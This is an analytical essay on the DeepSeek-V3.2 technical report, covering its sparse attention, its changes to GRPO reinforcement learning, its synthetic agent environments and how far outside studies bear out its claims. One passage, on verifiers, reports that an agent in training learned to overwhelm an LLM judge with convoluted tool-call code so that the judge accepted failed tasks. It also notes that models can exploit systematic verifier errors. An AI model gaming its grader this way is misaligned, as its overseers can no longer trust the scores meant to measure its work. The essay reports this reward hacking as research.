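# The DeepSeek-V3.2 Report: Its Claims about Reinforcement Learning, Agents and Parity with Closed Models

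## The report and what it claims

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, together with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant for long reasoning. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. In its model card, DeepSeek (2026) releases the weights and code of V3.2 under the MIT License, which allows commercial use and modification. The same licence covers Speciale, as the blogger Willison (2025) noted on release day in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The accompanying technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), is subtitled "Pushing the Frontier of Open Large Language Models". In it, DeepSeek claims that more reinforcement learning, many synthetic practice tasks and a way of reasoning during tool use enabled an open-weight model to match OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek also claims that Speciale matched Google's Gemini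 3 Pro, which the report calls the leading closed system of the time.

### Training, rewards and agents

Companies train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. It picks up most of its knowledge of the world in this phase, which has usually taken most of the computing power. Post-training is everything afterwards. It tends to start with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

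For some questions, a program called a verifier can score the answers, either by comparing the final number in a maths answer with the known solution or by running generated code against tests. Training a model on these scores is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the term Raschka uses in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*. Because nobody has to grade the answers by hand, a company can run the method at very large scale. But Raschka quotes DeepSeek's own researchers as saying that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic, and that a mathematical proof has no final number to compare.

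An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to do something like search the web or run a command. Other software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next call. An agent that repairs a bug might read some files, edit one, run the tests, see that some fail and edit again. All of this has to fit into the context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, which for V3.2 is roughly 128,000 tokens.

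### From V3 to V3.2

The model family began with DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. V3.2 has the same total and per-token parameter counts. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours used to train the model, or under 0.2%.

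The next release, on 20 January 2025, was R1, a model built to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek (2025) credited it to "large-scale RL in post-training" on top of the V3 base model. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero with RL alone. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came from fixed rules that checked whether the answer matched, the code ran and the output followed the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but DeepSeek concedes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the company therefore alternated between imitation and RL. It began with a few thousand example conversations, ran RL on reasoning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a second round of RL that also aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness.

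V3.1, released in August 2025, combined the two kinds of model in one. Users can switch between a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers or calls a tool, and a non-thinking mode, in which it does not. According to DeepSeek (2025), the V3.1-Terminus update of 22 September mixed up Chinese and English less often and improved the coding and search agents. V3.2-Exp, an experimental release, followed a week later. Its only architectural change was a form of attention that needs less computation.

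V3.2 has exactly the same architecture as V3.2-Exp but different post-training, so the older model is a useful baseline. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek reports 85.0 for both models. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real software bugs, the score rose from 67.8 to 73.1, and the rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, rose from 2121 to 2386. The changes in post-training therefore improved reasoning and agent work but did little for knowledge. DeepSeek both increased RL and added new training tasks, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

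V3.2 is no longer DeepSeek's newest model. DeepSeek released a preview of V4, with a context window of a million tokens, on 24 April 2026 and made V4-Pro generally available on 13 August, according to its release list (DeepSeek, 2026).

### The diagnosis of a widening gap

When DeepSeek announced V3, it was thrilled to "see the gap between open and closed models narrowing" (DeepSeek, 2024). But a year later, it wrote in the introduction to the *DeepSeek-V3.2* report that the gap "appears to be widening". According to the report, open-weight developers such as MiniMax, Moonshot and Qwen kept improving, but the closed models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI improved faster, especially on complex tasks.

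DeepSeek gives three reasons why open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Most open-weight models use standard attention, which needs steeply more computation as the text gets longer, and this hinders both deployment and post-training. Their developers put too little computing power into post-training, which limits the models' performance on hard problems. And as agents the models generalise poorly, handling unfamiliar tools and following instructions less reliably than closed models do.

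DeepSeek cites the release pages of rival models as evidence of a widening gap, but it doesn't measure the gap over time. It also gives no figures for what other developers spend on post-training. Its claim about agents has better support. DeepSeek cites three outside benchmarks for it, and its own results agree. On MCP-Mark, a test of multi-step tool use, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 20.4% of tasks and GPT-5 solved 50.9%. Each cause DeepSeek names matches a remedy it had ready, which is a reason for caution. The diagnosis may still be right, but it is the working hypothesis of a company with a product to release. Some commentary treated it as more than a hypothesis, and Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* presents the widening gap as fact.

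### Cheaper attention for long texts

Attention is the step in which the model, at each token, draws information from earlier tokens. Standard attention weighs every earlier token each time, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation, which is O(L²) for a text of length L.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced in V3.2-Exp, adds a small component, the lightning indexer, before the main attention step. For each new token, the indexer gives every earlier token a relevance score. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs the main attention on those alone. Raschka compares this with the older sliding-window method, which keeps only the most recent tokens. The indexer learns which tokens to pick and can pick them from anywhere in the text. DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to reproduce the pattern of full attention.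 It then switched the selection on and trained the whole model on 943.7 billion further tokens.

The computation for the main attention falls from O(L²) to O(Lk), where k is the number of selected tokens (2,048), so it grows only in proportion to the length of the text. At the end of a 128K text, the model attends to about one in 64 of the earlier tokens. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so its computation remains O(L²), but with a much smaller constant because the indexer is small and can use 8-bit arithmetic. The saving was large enough that DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half when it launched V3.2-Exp.

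Sparse attention skips most of the text, which could easily make a model worse, but there is fairly good evidence that it did little harm here. DeepSeek matched the training set-up of V3.2-Exp to that of V3.1-Terminus, so that sparse attention would be the main difference between them. The scores moved a little in both directions. They fell from 21.7 to 19.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from 86.1 to 83.6 on the HMMT mathematics competition, but rose from 38.5 to 40.1 on the web-search test BrowseComp. Outsiders then tested V3.2-Exp on long texts with questions DeepSeek had not seen. It scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on AA-LCR and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench. Sparse attention may still cause a modest loss on some kinds of hard reasoning, but these tests would have shown a collapse on long texts.

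DeepSeek could hardly carry out the rest of its programme without an efficient way to process long contexts. In RL, the model must generate each answer in full before it can be scored, over thousands of training steps, and reasoning answers are long. Speciale used about 77,000 tokens per problem on Codeforces. Agents also fill their context with tool results, which stay there while the task goes on. In DeepSeek's web-search tests, more than a fifth of the cases exceeded the 128K window.

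### The claims, and the two models behind them

With the attention mechanism in place, DeepSeek's case rests on five claims:

- DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the cost of pre-training on RL, and this extra training produced the gains in reasoning.
- It built over 1,800 environments (the data, tools and rules within which an agent works) and 85,000 prompts for training agents.
- V3.2 combines reasoning with tool use, keeping its earlier reasoning from one tool call to the next.
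- V3.2 performs comparably to GPT-5.
- Speciale surpasses GPT-5 and reasons on a par with Gemini 3 Pro, with gold-medal results in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and International Olympiad in Informatics.

Some of these claims are narrower than they sound. The launch announcement by DeepSeek (2025) lists the 1,800 environments and the 85,000 prompts together, but only 4,417 of the prompts are tasks from the synthetic environments. Most of the others are search and coding tasks that use real tools. DeepSeek also claims parity with GPT-5 without qualification in the report's abstract, but limits the claim to reasoning in the results and conclusion.

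The abstract's two parity claims concern different models, V3.2 and Speciale, which share an architecture but differ in training. For V3.2, DeepSeek combined data on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, much of it generated by specialist models for each field, and penalised long answers during RL to keep the model affordable. It trained Speciale on reasoning data alone and relaxed the length penalty. It also added the data and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model released the previous week and trained to grade its own proofs. This partly addresses a weakness of simple answer-checking, which doesn't test whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound.

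Speciale cannot call tools, so it cannot search, run code or work as an agent. DeepSeek's strongest reasoning results and its agent results therefore come from different models. Speciale rivals Gemini 3 Pro in mathematics, while V3.2, which can work as an agent, is by DeepSeek's own account slightly below Gemini 3 Pro in reasoning. DeepSeek also treated Speciale as an experiment. It released the weights but served the model only through a temporary address that expired on 15 December 2025. In an informal trial, Willison asked both models to draw a pelican on a bicycle in code. V3.2 reasoned briefly and produced a passable picture. Speciale reasoned for at least ten minutes and drew a distorted bicycle and a pelican that was mostly an oval. One prompt proves little, but long reasoning clearly doesn't help with every task.

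### What kinds of evidence there are

DeepSeek supports these claims in quite different ways. It gives a mathematical argument for some of its changes to the RL algorithm, so anyone can check the algebra, and other groups can try the changes on their own models. For the synthetic tasks, it ran controlled experiments, such as training a model on those tasks alone and testing it on agent benchmarks it had not trained on. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than a ranking of models by benchmark score, though DeepSeek designed and ran them itself.

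The evidence for parity with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is benchmark scores. DeepSeek compiled the main tables, and for two of the agent benchmarks it ran every model in its own test environment. Because the weights are open, outsiders can repeat such tests more freely than they could with a closed model. They can also inspect the competition results, since DeepSeek offers its final submissions for "secondary verification" in a model card that Terom reposted in *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

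The claim about RL spending has the least support of all, and it may have the widest consequences. Geopolitechs reports that the DeepSeek researcher Gou Zhibin sees Gemini 3 as evidence that scaling up pre-training still works, and Speciale as evidence that scaling up RL can work equally well. If he is right, developers with modest pre-training budgets have another way to catch up. But DeepSeek publishes no breakdown of the 10% figure and no curve of performance against RL budget. It says only that scores kept improving as the budget grew.

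## The reinforcement-learning method: derivations and later tests

More computing power for RL helps only if training stays stable over thousands of steps. Most of what DeepSeek discloses about its RL method is about keeping training stable.

### From specialists to one model

DeepSeek started with separate copies of the pre-trained model and turned each into a specialist using large-scale RL. The fields were mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agent work, agentic coding, agentic search, writing and general question answering. The specialists then wrote example answers, and DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate those answers, a step known as distillation.

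*DeepSeek-V3.2* states that models trained this way were only marginally weaker than the specialists, and that further RL closed the gap. It gives no scores for the specialists, so outsiders can't check either claim.

The further RL is a single stage that mixes reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. R1 was trained in successive stages, which can make a model lose earlier skills as it learns later ones. DeepSeek mixes the tasks to avoid this.

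The rewards depend on the task. For reasoning and agent tasks, fixed rules check the outcome, a length penalty lowers the reward for long answers, and a language-consistency reward discourages mixing languages, which was a problem in R1-Zero. Fixed rules can't judge the quality of writing, so for general requests a language model grades the answer against a rubric specific to the prompt. DeepSeek doesn't disclose how it weights these rewards.

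### The GRPO objective

The RL algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and correct answers earn 1, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

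RL researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. DeepSeek generates a large batch of answers, or rollouts, with one version of the policy ($\pi_{old}$), splits the batch into parts and updates the model after each part. By the later parts, the current policy ($\pi_\theta$) has moved away from the one that wrote the answers, and the data is then "off-policy". GRPO compensates with an importance ratio for each token, $r_{i,t} = \pi_\theta / \pi_{old}$, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Each token then contributes the term

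$$\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

Training maximises the average of this term, first over the $|o_i|$ tokens of each answer, then over the $G$ answers in the group and over all questions. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a token in a good answer is 1.2 times as likely as before, or a token in a bad answer is 0.8 times as likely. The last term, $D_{i,t}$, estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a fixed reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

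Raschka writes that V3.2 keeps GRPO's original normalisation, but DeepSeek's printed formula only partly supports this. Original GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows in a comparison of algorithms. DeepSeek's formula only subtracts the mean. Dividing gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. When 1 answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 0.94 without the division and 3.9 with it. When 8 are correct, each has an advantage of 0.5 without the division and 1 with it.

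Raschka is right about the other part, the division by answer length (length normalisation). It gives every answer the same total weight, so each token of a wrong 20,000-token answer is penalised a tenth as much as each token of a wrong 2,000-token answer. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested length normalisation on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and found that training stayed stable but the model ended up worse. DeepSeek concedes that V3.2 needs more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro for answers of similar quality. Length normalisation may be part of the reason, though DeepSeek reports no experiment on this.

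DeepSeek then makes four changes to keep GRPO stable: a corrected KL estimate, a filter for stale answers, and two rules that make training reproduce the conditions under which the model generated its answers.

### Correcting the KL penalty

GRPO normally estimates the KL divergence with a formula called K3. Writing $\rho = \pi_{ref}/\pi_\theta$ for the reference model's probability of a token divided by the current policy's, the estimate is

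$$K3 = \rho - \log\rho - 1$$

When the current policy itself writes the tokens, K3 gives the right divergence on average. But training uses the gradient of the estimate, and that is where the trouble starts. Differentiating K3 gives

$$\nabla K3 = (1-\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

The weight $(1-\rho)$ has no lower limit. If training has made a token far less likely than it is under the reference model, $\rho$ is huge and a single sample can dominate the update.

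DeepSeek multiplies K3 by the importance ratio $r$ before differentiating. Because $r$ also depends on the current policy, the product rule adds a second term, and most of the expression cancels:

$$\nabla(r\,K3) = r\,(K3 + 1 - \rho)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta = r\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{ref}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

Averaged over tokens from the old policy, this is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence at that position.

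Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1, while the current and old policies both give it 0.001. Then $\rho$ is 100 and $r$ is 1. K3 weights the gradient of the token's log-probability by 1 − 100 = −99, and the corrected version weights it by log(0.01), or about −4.6. Training minimises the penalty, so both versions push the token's probability up, but K3's weight is about 21 times as large. If both policies gave the token a probability of 0.00001, the weights would be −9,999 and about −9.2.

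Zhang, Liu and colleagues (May 2025) had already pointed out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's KL term lacks the importance weight, and had given the same corrected estimator as DeepSeek.

The algebra is correct for each token but not for a whole answer. An early token changes which later tokens the model is likely to produce, and summing separate per-token gradients misses that effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies the divergence over whole answers. An exact correction for off-policy data would need the importance ratio of the entire answer, which varies greatly for long answers.

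Their experiments also suggest that the old estimator is less dangerous than DeepSeek implies. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, GRPO's usual version, with K3 in the loss, was stable. They explain that on fresh data its gradient is, on average, that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. That makes it a sensible penalty, though not the one in GRPO's formula. It scored lower on both models than an alternative that subtracts a simpler KL estimate from the reward and has an unbiased gradient for whole answers. At the weakest penalty, the alternative's relative gain for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. This supports DeepSeek's general concern about biased gradients, but the main experiments don't include DeepSeek's corrected formula.

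The correction probably matters less in mathematics than elsewhere. DeepSeek found that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better there, and the KL estimator has no effect when $\beta$ is zero.

### Discarding stale failures

DeepSeek ignores some wrong answers altogether. It drops an answer from the reward part of the objective if its advantage is negative and

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_{old}}{\pi_\theta} > \delta$$

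that is, if the current policy finds the answer much less likely, on average per token, than the policy that wrote it. The threshold $\delta$ is a setting that DeepSeek doesn't disclose. Its reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and can be misled by mistakes it would no longer make. DeepSeek writes that the filter stabilised some training runs that were otherwise unstable, but gives no figures.

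Positive and negative log-ratios can cancel in this rule's average, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *CARM*. If one token has become ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the ratios are 10 and 0.1, the logarithms sum to zero, and the answer looks fresh. Their score, also called CARM, takes the absolute value of each logarithm before averaging. Cancellation also occurs in practice. When they applied both scores to 1,024 real answers, 195 passed the signed average but failed CARM, and one did the reverse. The two filters had different thresholds, so the exact count means little.

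They then trained two Qwen models on mathematics and tested them with 16 answers per problem. On the 4B model, average accuracy over four test sets was 43.7% with no filter for stale answers, 61.6% with a signed average and 63.5% with CARM. On the 9B model, the figures were 64.1%, 67.3% and 70.4%. Filtering helped the smaller model a great deal, and fixing the cancellation added about two points on the 4B model and three on the 9B. Their signed filter was stricter than DeepSeek's because it removed answers that had drifted in either direction, whether they were right or wrong.

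Filtering only stale answers that were wrong, as DeepSeek chose to do, did much worse than filtering all stale answers. On three years of the AIME mathematics competition, the 9B model scored 75.6% when all stale answers were filtered and 60.3% when only those with negative advantages (the wrong answers) were. The same model scored 70.4% on AIME with no filter in the main experiment, so filtering only wrong answers may have been worse than not filtering at all. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, however, filtering only wrong answers gave 42.2%, compared with 38.5% for no filter and 50.6% for filtering all stale answers.

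This result raises a concern about DeepSeek's rule but doesn't test it directly. Zhang and colleagues used their own score and threshold in both arms, on a model with about 1/75 of V3.2's parameters. A one-sided filter could behave quite differently with a looser threshold that removes only the most extreme answers.

### Keeping the same experts

A mixture-of-experts model has an additional source of instability. Companies generate answers with one program, optimised for speed, and train with another, and the two programs round numbers slightly differently. This changes an ordinary network's output a little, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can make the router choose a different expert when scores are nearly tied, which sends the token through different parameters.

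Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 10% of routing decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens met a different expert in at least one layer. DeepSeek's remedy, Keep Routing, records the experts used while the model writes an answer and forces the same choice during training. Ma and colleagues tested essentially the same method under the name Rollout Routing Replay. It halved the KL divergence between the two programs, almost to the level of a comparable model without experts. The effect on GRPO training was large:

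| Training task and model | Best score without replay | Collapse at step | Best score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, 8 updates per batch | 48.84 | 120 | 68.05 |
| Maths, fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, 1 update per batch | 62.23 | 60 | 71.83 |
| Maths, base Qwen3-30B, 1 update per batch | 61.69 | 105 | 70.73 |
| Software repair, Qwen3-30B | 31.80 | 90 | 38.60 |
| Maths, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 23.55 | 100 | 26.43 |

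No run with replay collapsed. On the base model, a capped importance weight that corrects for the mismatch between the two programs also prevented collapse and reached 69.2.

Zheng and colleagues are more critical, pointing out that replay changes what the training optimises, because the updated model would sometimes have chosen other experts. When they updated the model only once per batch, replay brought no gain, and combining it with length normalisation lowered scores further. They attribute the conflict with Ma and colleagues to their own longer runs and harsher set-up, which used lower numerical precision during generation. When they reused each batch for several updates, however, training without replay collapsed early.

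DeepSeek also reuses its batches, so even the critical study supports Keep Routing in DeepSeek's situation. How much Keep Routing slows training depends on the software. Ma and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 3%, while Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Relax*, report 1.9% in their own training system and 32% in veRL, a widely used alternative. DeepSeek has used Keep Routing since the V3-0324 model, so it can't explain why V3.2 improved on its predecessors.

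### Keeping the same choice of tokens

The last change, Keep Sampling Mask, corrects a distortion that top-p sampling causes in the importance ratio. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens, to keep junk out of the answers, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. Suppose the surviving tokens hold 90% of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.45 then has a 0.5 chance of selection. If the training software still uses 0.45, the ratio is 0.9, although the model hasn't changed. DeepSeek stores the list of surviving tokens and applies it again in training, which brings the ratio back to 1. It reports, again without figures, that combining top-p sampling with the mask kept the model's language consistent.

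### The claim about scale

All of this shows how DeepSeek could run RL for longer, but not how much the additional RL achieved. DeepSeek credits the larger RL budget for the model's reasoning gains, yet the one training curve in its report covers RL on synthetic agent tasks alone.

The 10% figure is also vague. DeepSeek applies it to all of post-training in the introduction, but to RL in the results. It doesn't specify the pre-training run used for comparison, which could be V3's original training alone or also include the later training for sparse attention. It also doesn't say whether the total includes the specialists' RL.

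As an illustration only, 10% of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours is about 279,000 hours, more than 50 times the 5,000 that V3's post-training took. At the rental price of $2 per GPU hour that DeepSeek uses in its cost estimates, they would cost less than $600,000.

An RL budget of this size is believable but not unique. Zheng and colleagues used "hundreds of thousands of GPU hours" for their experiments with a 30B model, at five to six hours per update. That total covers many runs, so it is weak evidence of how much compute Alibaba uses for any one model. Their results also suggest a limit to the strategy, because once training was stable, different methods brought the same base model to a similar peak. One would expect this if pre-training largely determines how well a model can perform after RL.

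Some of the gains may have another explanation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" training on the outputs of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official called this training the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique, and people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. The accusation has not been shown to concern V3.2, and the distillation described in DeepSeek's report uses the company's own specialist models.

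Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, each on example answers from a different teacher model: a Qwen model, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. After enough RL, all three performed about equally well in mathematics. A company with a strong teacher of its own may therefore gain little from a rival's, at least in mathematics. The experiment didn't include a version without a teacher, and it didn't cover agent work.

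### What DeepSeek changed in V4

The training of DeepSeek's next model suggests which parts of the method the company still trusted. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company again trained specialists with GRPO, using settings close to the earlier ones. But it replaced the mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which the new model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that its teachers, more than ten specialist models, gave to every possible next token.

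DeepSeek writes that this largely avoids the performance loss common when developers merge skills through mixed RL. In the V3.2 report, it had praised mixed RL for balancing the same skills. The change suggests that the mixed stage was a weaker part of the V3.2 method than DeepSeek made it sound. It doesn't undermine the case for heavy RL, since the specialists still depend on it.

For V4, DeepSeek also addressed the mismatch between generation and training more directly, by writing low-level software meant to produce bit-for-bit identical results in both. This should remove many of the routing differences that Keep Routing was built to contain. But when the model learns from a batch in several steps, the later steps still use answers generated by an earlier version of the model.

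## Synthetic agent tasks and reasoning with tools: DeepSeek's own experiments

Training agents with RL takes environments to act in as well as a way to check the results. DeepSeek assembled both for 85,267 tasks, in four sets:

| Task set | Tasks | Share | Tools and data | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Real | Synthetic |
| Code repair | 24,667 | 29% | Real | Taken from the internet |
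| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | Synthetic | Synthetic |

The general tasks share 1,827 synthetic environments, about 2.4 tasks to each. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, none of the prompts comes from actual user interactions.

### Search and coding tasks

To create search questions, DeepSeek samples little-known people, places and things from web pages. One agent researches each of them with search tools and writes a question and answer. Several other agents, which differ in model version and system prompt, then try to answer the question. Another agent, which also has search tools, checks all the answers several times. DeepSeek keeps the question only if this agent finds the first agent's answer correct and every other answer wrong.

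This filter selects hard questions but could also select faulty ones. If the reference answer is wrong, competent agents' answers won't match it, and the question will look hard. The quality of the set therefore depends on the checking agent, whose error rate DeepSeek doesn't report.

For code repair, DeepSeek collected millions of reported issues from GitHub, each paired with the code change that resolved it. It filtered these pairs with fixed rules and a language model, then had an agent install each project's packages and run its tests. DeepSeek accepts an environment only if the known fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks no test that passed before. This shows that the environment works, though the tests could still reject a correct repair that differs from the known one. In the code-interpreter tasks, the model must solve problems in mathematics, logic and data science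 by running code in a notebook.

### Building an environment

For the general tasks, an agent builds the whole environment:

1. The agent starts with a task category, such as travel planning, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It finds or generates relevant data and stores it in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools for using the data, each of them a function.
3. It proposes a simple task, with a solution and a verifier written in Python. The solution can call the tools and do calculations, but it can't read the database directly, so the task must be solvable with the tools alone.
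4. It runs the solution. If the verifier rejects the result, the agent rewrites the solution or the verifier until the result passes.
5. It makes the task harder in stages, updating the solution and verifier each time and adding tools where the existing ones aren't enough.

DeepSeek then ran RL on these tasks and kept only those that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter is lenient, since a task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing. But under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail.

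DeepSeek's published example task is planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The traveller doesn't want to repeat any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and everything must be in the city chosen for that day. The limits for the second day depend on the price of the hotel, and are looser for cheaper hotels. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and each be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan.

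If the database held ten cities, each with ten hotels, ten restaurants and ten attractions, there would be over 500 trillion possible plans, but a verifier would only have to look up the 15 entries in the plan submitted. This is what DeepSeek means by tasks that are hard to solve and easy to verify.

However, this example is easier than the number of plans suggests. Only the second day has a budget, and if the hotel costs 200 to 500 yuan, the only remaining condition is that one restaurant has a rating of 3.2 or more. Unless such hotels are rare in the database, an agent that notices this can find a valid plan quickly. Much of the work is gathering information, because the tools list hotels and restaurants by city and can't filter them by price or rating.

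### Can the verifiers be trusted?

The same agent writes the task, the solution and the verifier, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. If the verifier for the Hangzhou trip didn't check for repeated restaurants, it would accept a faulty solution, and the task would survive the 100-attempt filter more easily than a sound one. DeepSeek gives no error rate for its verifiers. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek released neither the pipeline nor the environments, so outsiders can't measure the error rate either.

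Wang and colleagues built a similar open pipeline and used it to make 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks, for about $57 per 100 environments. They then had two language models inspect a sample of 100 environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and judged 14.0% of the tasks impossible, while the figures for the other were 83% and 11.5%. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs. DeepSeek's environments may well have similar bugs, but its 100-attempt filter should remove most of the impossible tasks.

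Wang and colleagues also compared ways of checking success. Before training, their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 53.8 on BFCLv3, a test of calling functions correctly, and 6.7 on MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools. Training with verifiers made only of code raised the first score to 60.0 but lowered the second slightly, to 5.6. When a language model made the final judgement using the code's findings, the scores were 65.9 and 11.2. DeepSeek's verifiers are code, but success may be easier to check in its tasks. In the Hangzhou example the agent submits its plan in a fixed format, whereas the code in Wang and colleagues' environments has to infer success largely from changes in a database.

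Language models that act as judges can also be fooled. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned during RL to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept failures. Adding a style check solved the problem.

The damage from such errors depends on their pattern. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that, in some studies, training tolerated verifiers with double-digit error rates. But systematic errors can delay training or make it collapse, and the overall error rate doesn't predict which will happen. A forgotten constraint is a systematic error, since a model can learn to exploit it every time.

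### Do the synthetic tasks teach general skills?

DeepSeek first tested whether its tasks were hard enough to be useful. It sampled 50 general tasks and measured how often four models solved them within one, two or four attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
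| GPT-5 | 62% | 75% | 82% |

With 50 tasks, the 95% interval is roughly 6–24% for V3.2-Exp and 48–74% for GPT-5. The gap is therefore real, but the sample is too small to rank GPT-5 above Gemini 3 Pro with confidence. DeepSeek also used V3.2-Exp to create the tasks, so a model can evidently write tasks that it usually fails to solve. Some of the failures may come from a faulty verifier or an ambiguous prompt, and the experiment can't separate these from real difficulty.

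DeepSeek then tested whether the skills transfer. It trained a fine-tuned V3.2 checkpoint that had not yet undergone RL, using RL on only the synthetic general tasks in non-thinking mode. Scores rose substantially on MCP-Universe, on MCP-Mark and on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. DeepSeek charts the gains but doesn't give the figures. The design is a good test of transfer because it rules out long reasoning and the other RL data as explanations.

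DeepSeek also claims that RL on search and code alone doesn't improve these three benchmarks, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The comparison model is V3.2-Exp, which had no RL in the synthetic environments. But it is a separate release with its own post-training, and DeepSeek doesn't show that the two models had the same fine-tuning or amount of RL. A proper control would have started from the same fine-tuned model and been trained for the same number of steps on only search and code tasks.

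The open rebuild supports the main finding. Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 526 of their environments, none designed for a particular benchmark, and all three improved overall on BFCLv3, τ²-bench and MCP-Universe. On τ²-bench, the 8B model rose from 26.4% to 33.5%. But the gains on BFCLv3 came mostly on easy tasks. The 8B model gained 26.7 points on tasks that needed few tool calls and only 1.1 on those that needed many. Much of what these small models learned may have been basic tool use, such as correct formatting, rather than planning. V3.2 is far larger and could have learned more, but DeepSeek doesn't break down its results by difficulty.

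Good evidence also supports using many environments. Wang and colleagues' 4B model got much worse when trained on only ten environments, improved with 100, and improved more with 526. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, used 849 trained models and 458,752 synthetic tasks. It found that as the number of tasks grew, adding new tools and new database contents became more useful than writing more tasks for the same tools. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.4 tasks per environment is consistent with this result, although Szot and colleagues fine-tuned their models on successful examples and didn't use RL.

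*ToolSpace* (2026) objects to building the database first and then the tools, as DeepSeek does, because the resulting tools may not behave like any real interface. This could limit what a model learns, but DeepSeek's model improved on benchmarks with real tools, so it evidently doesn't prevent transfer.

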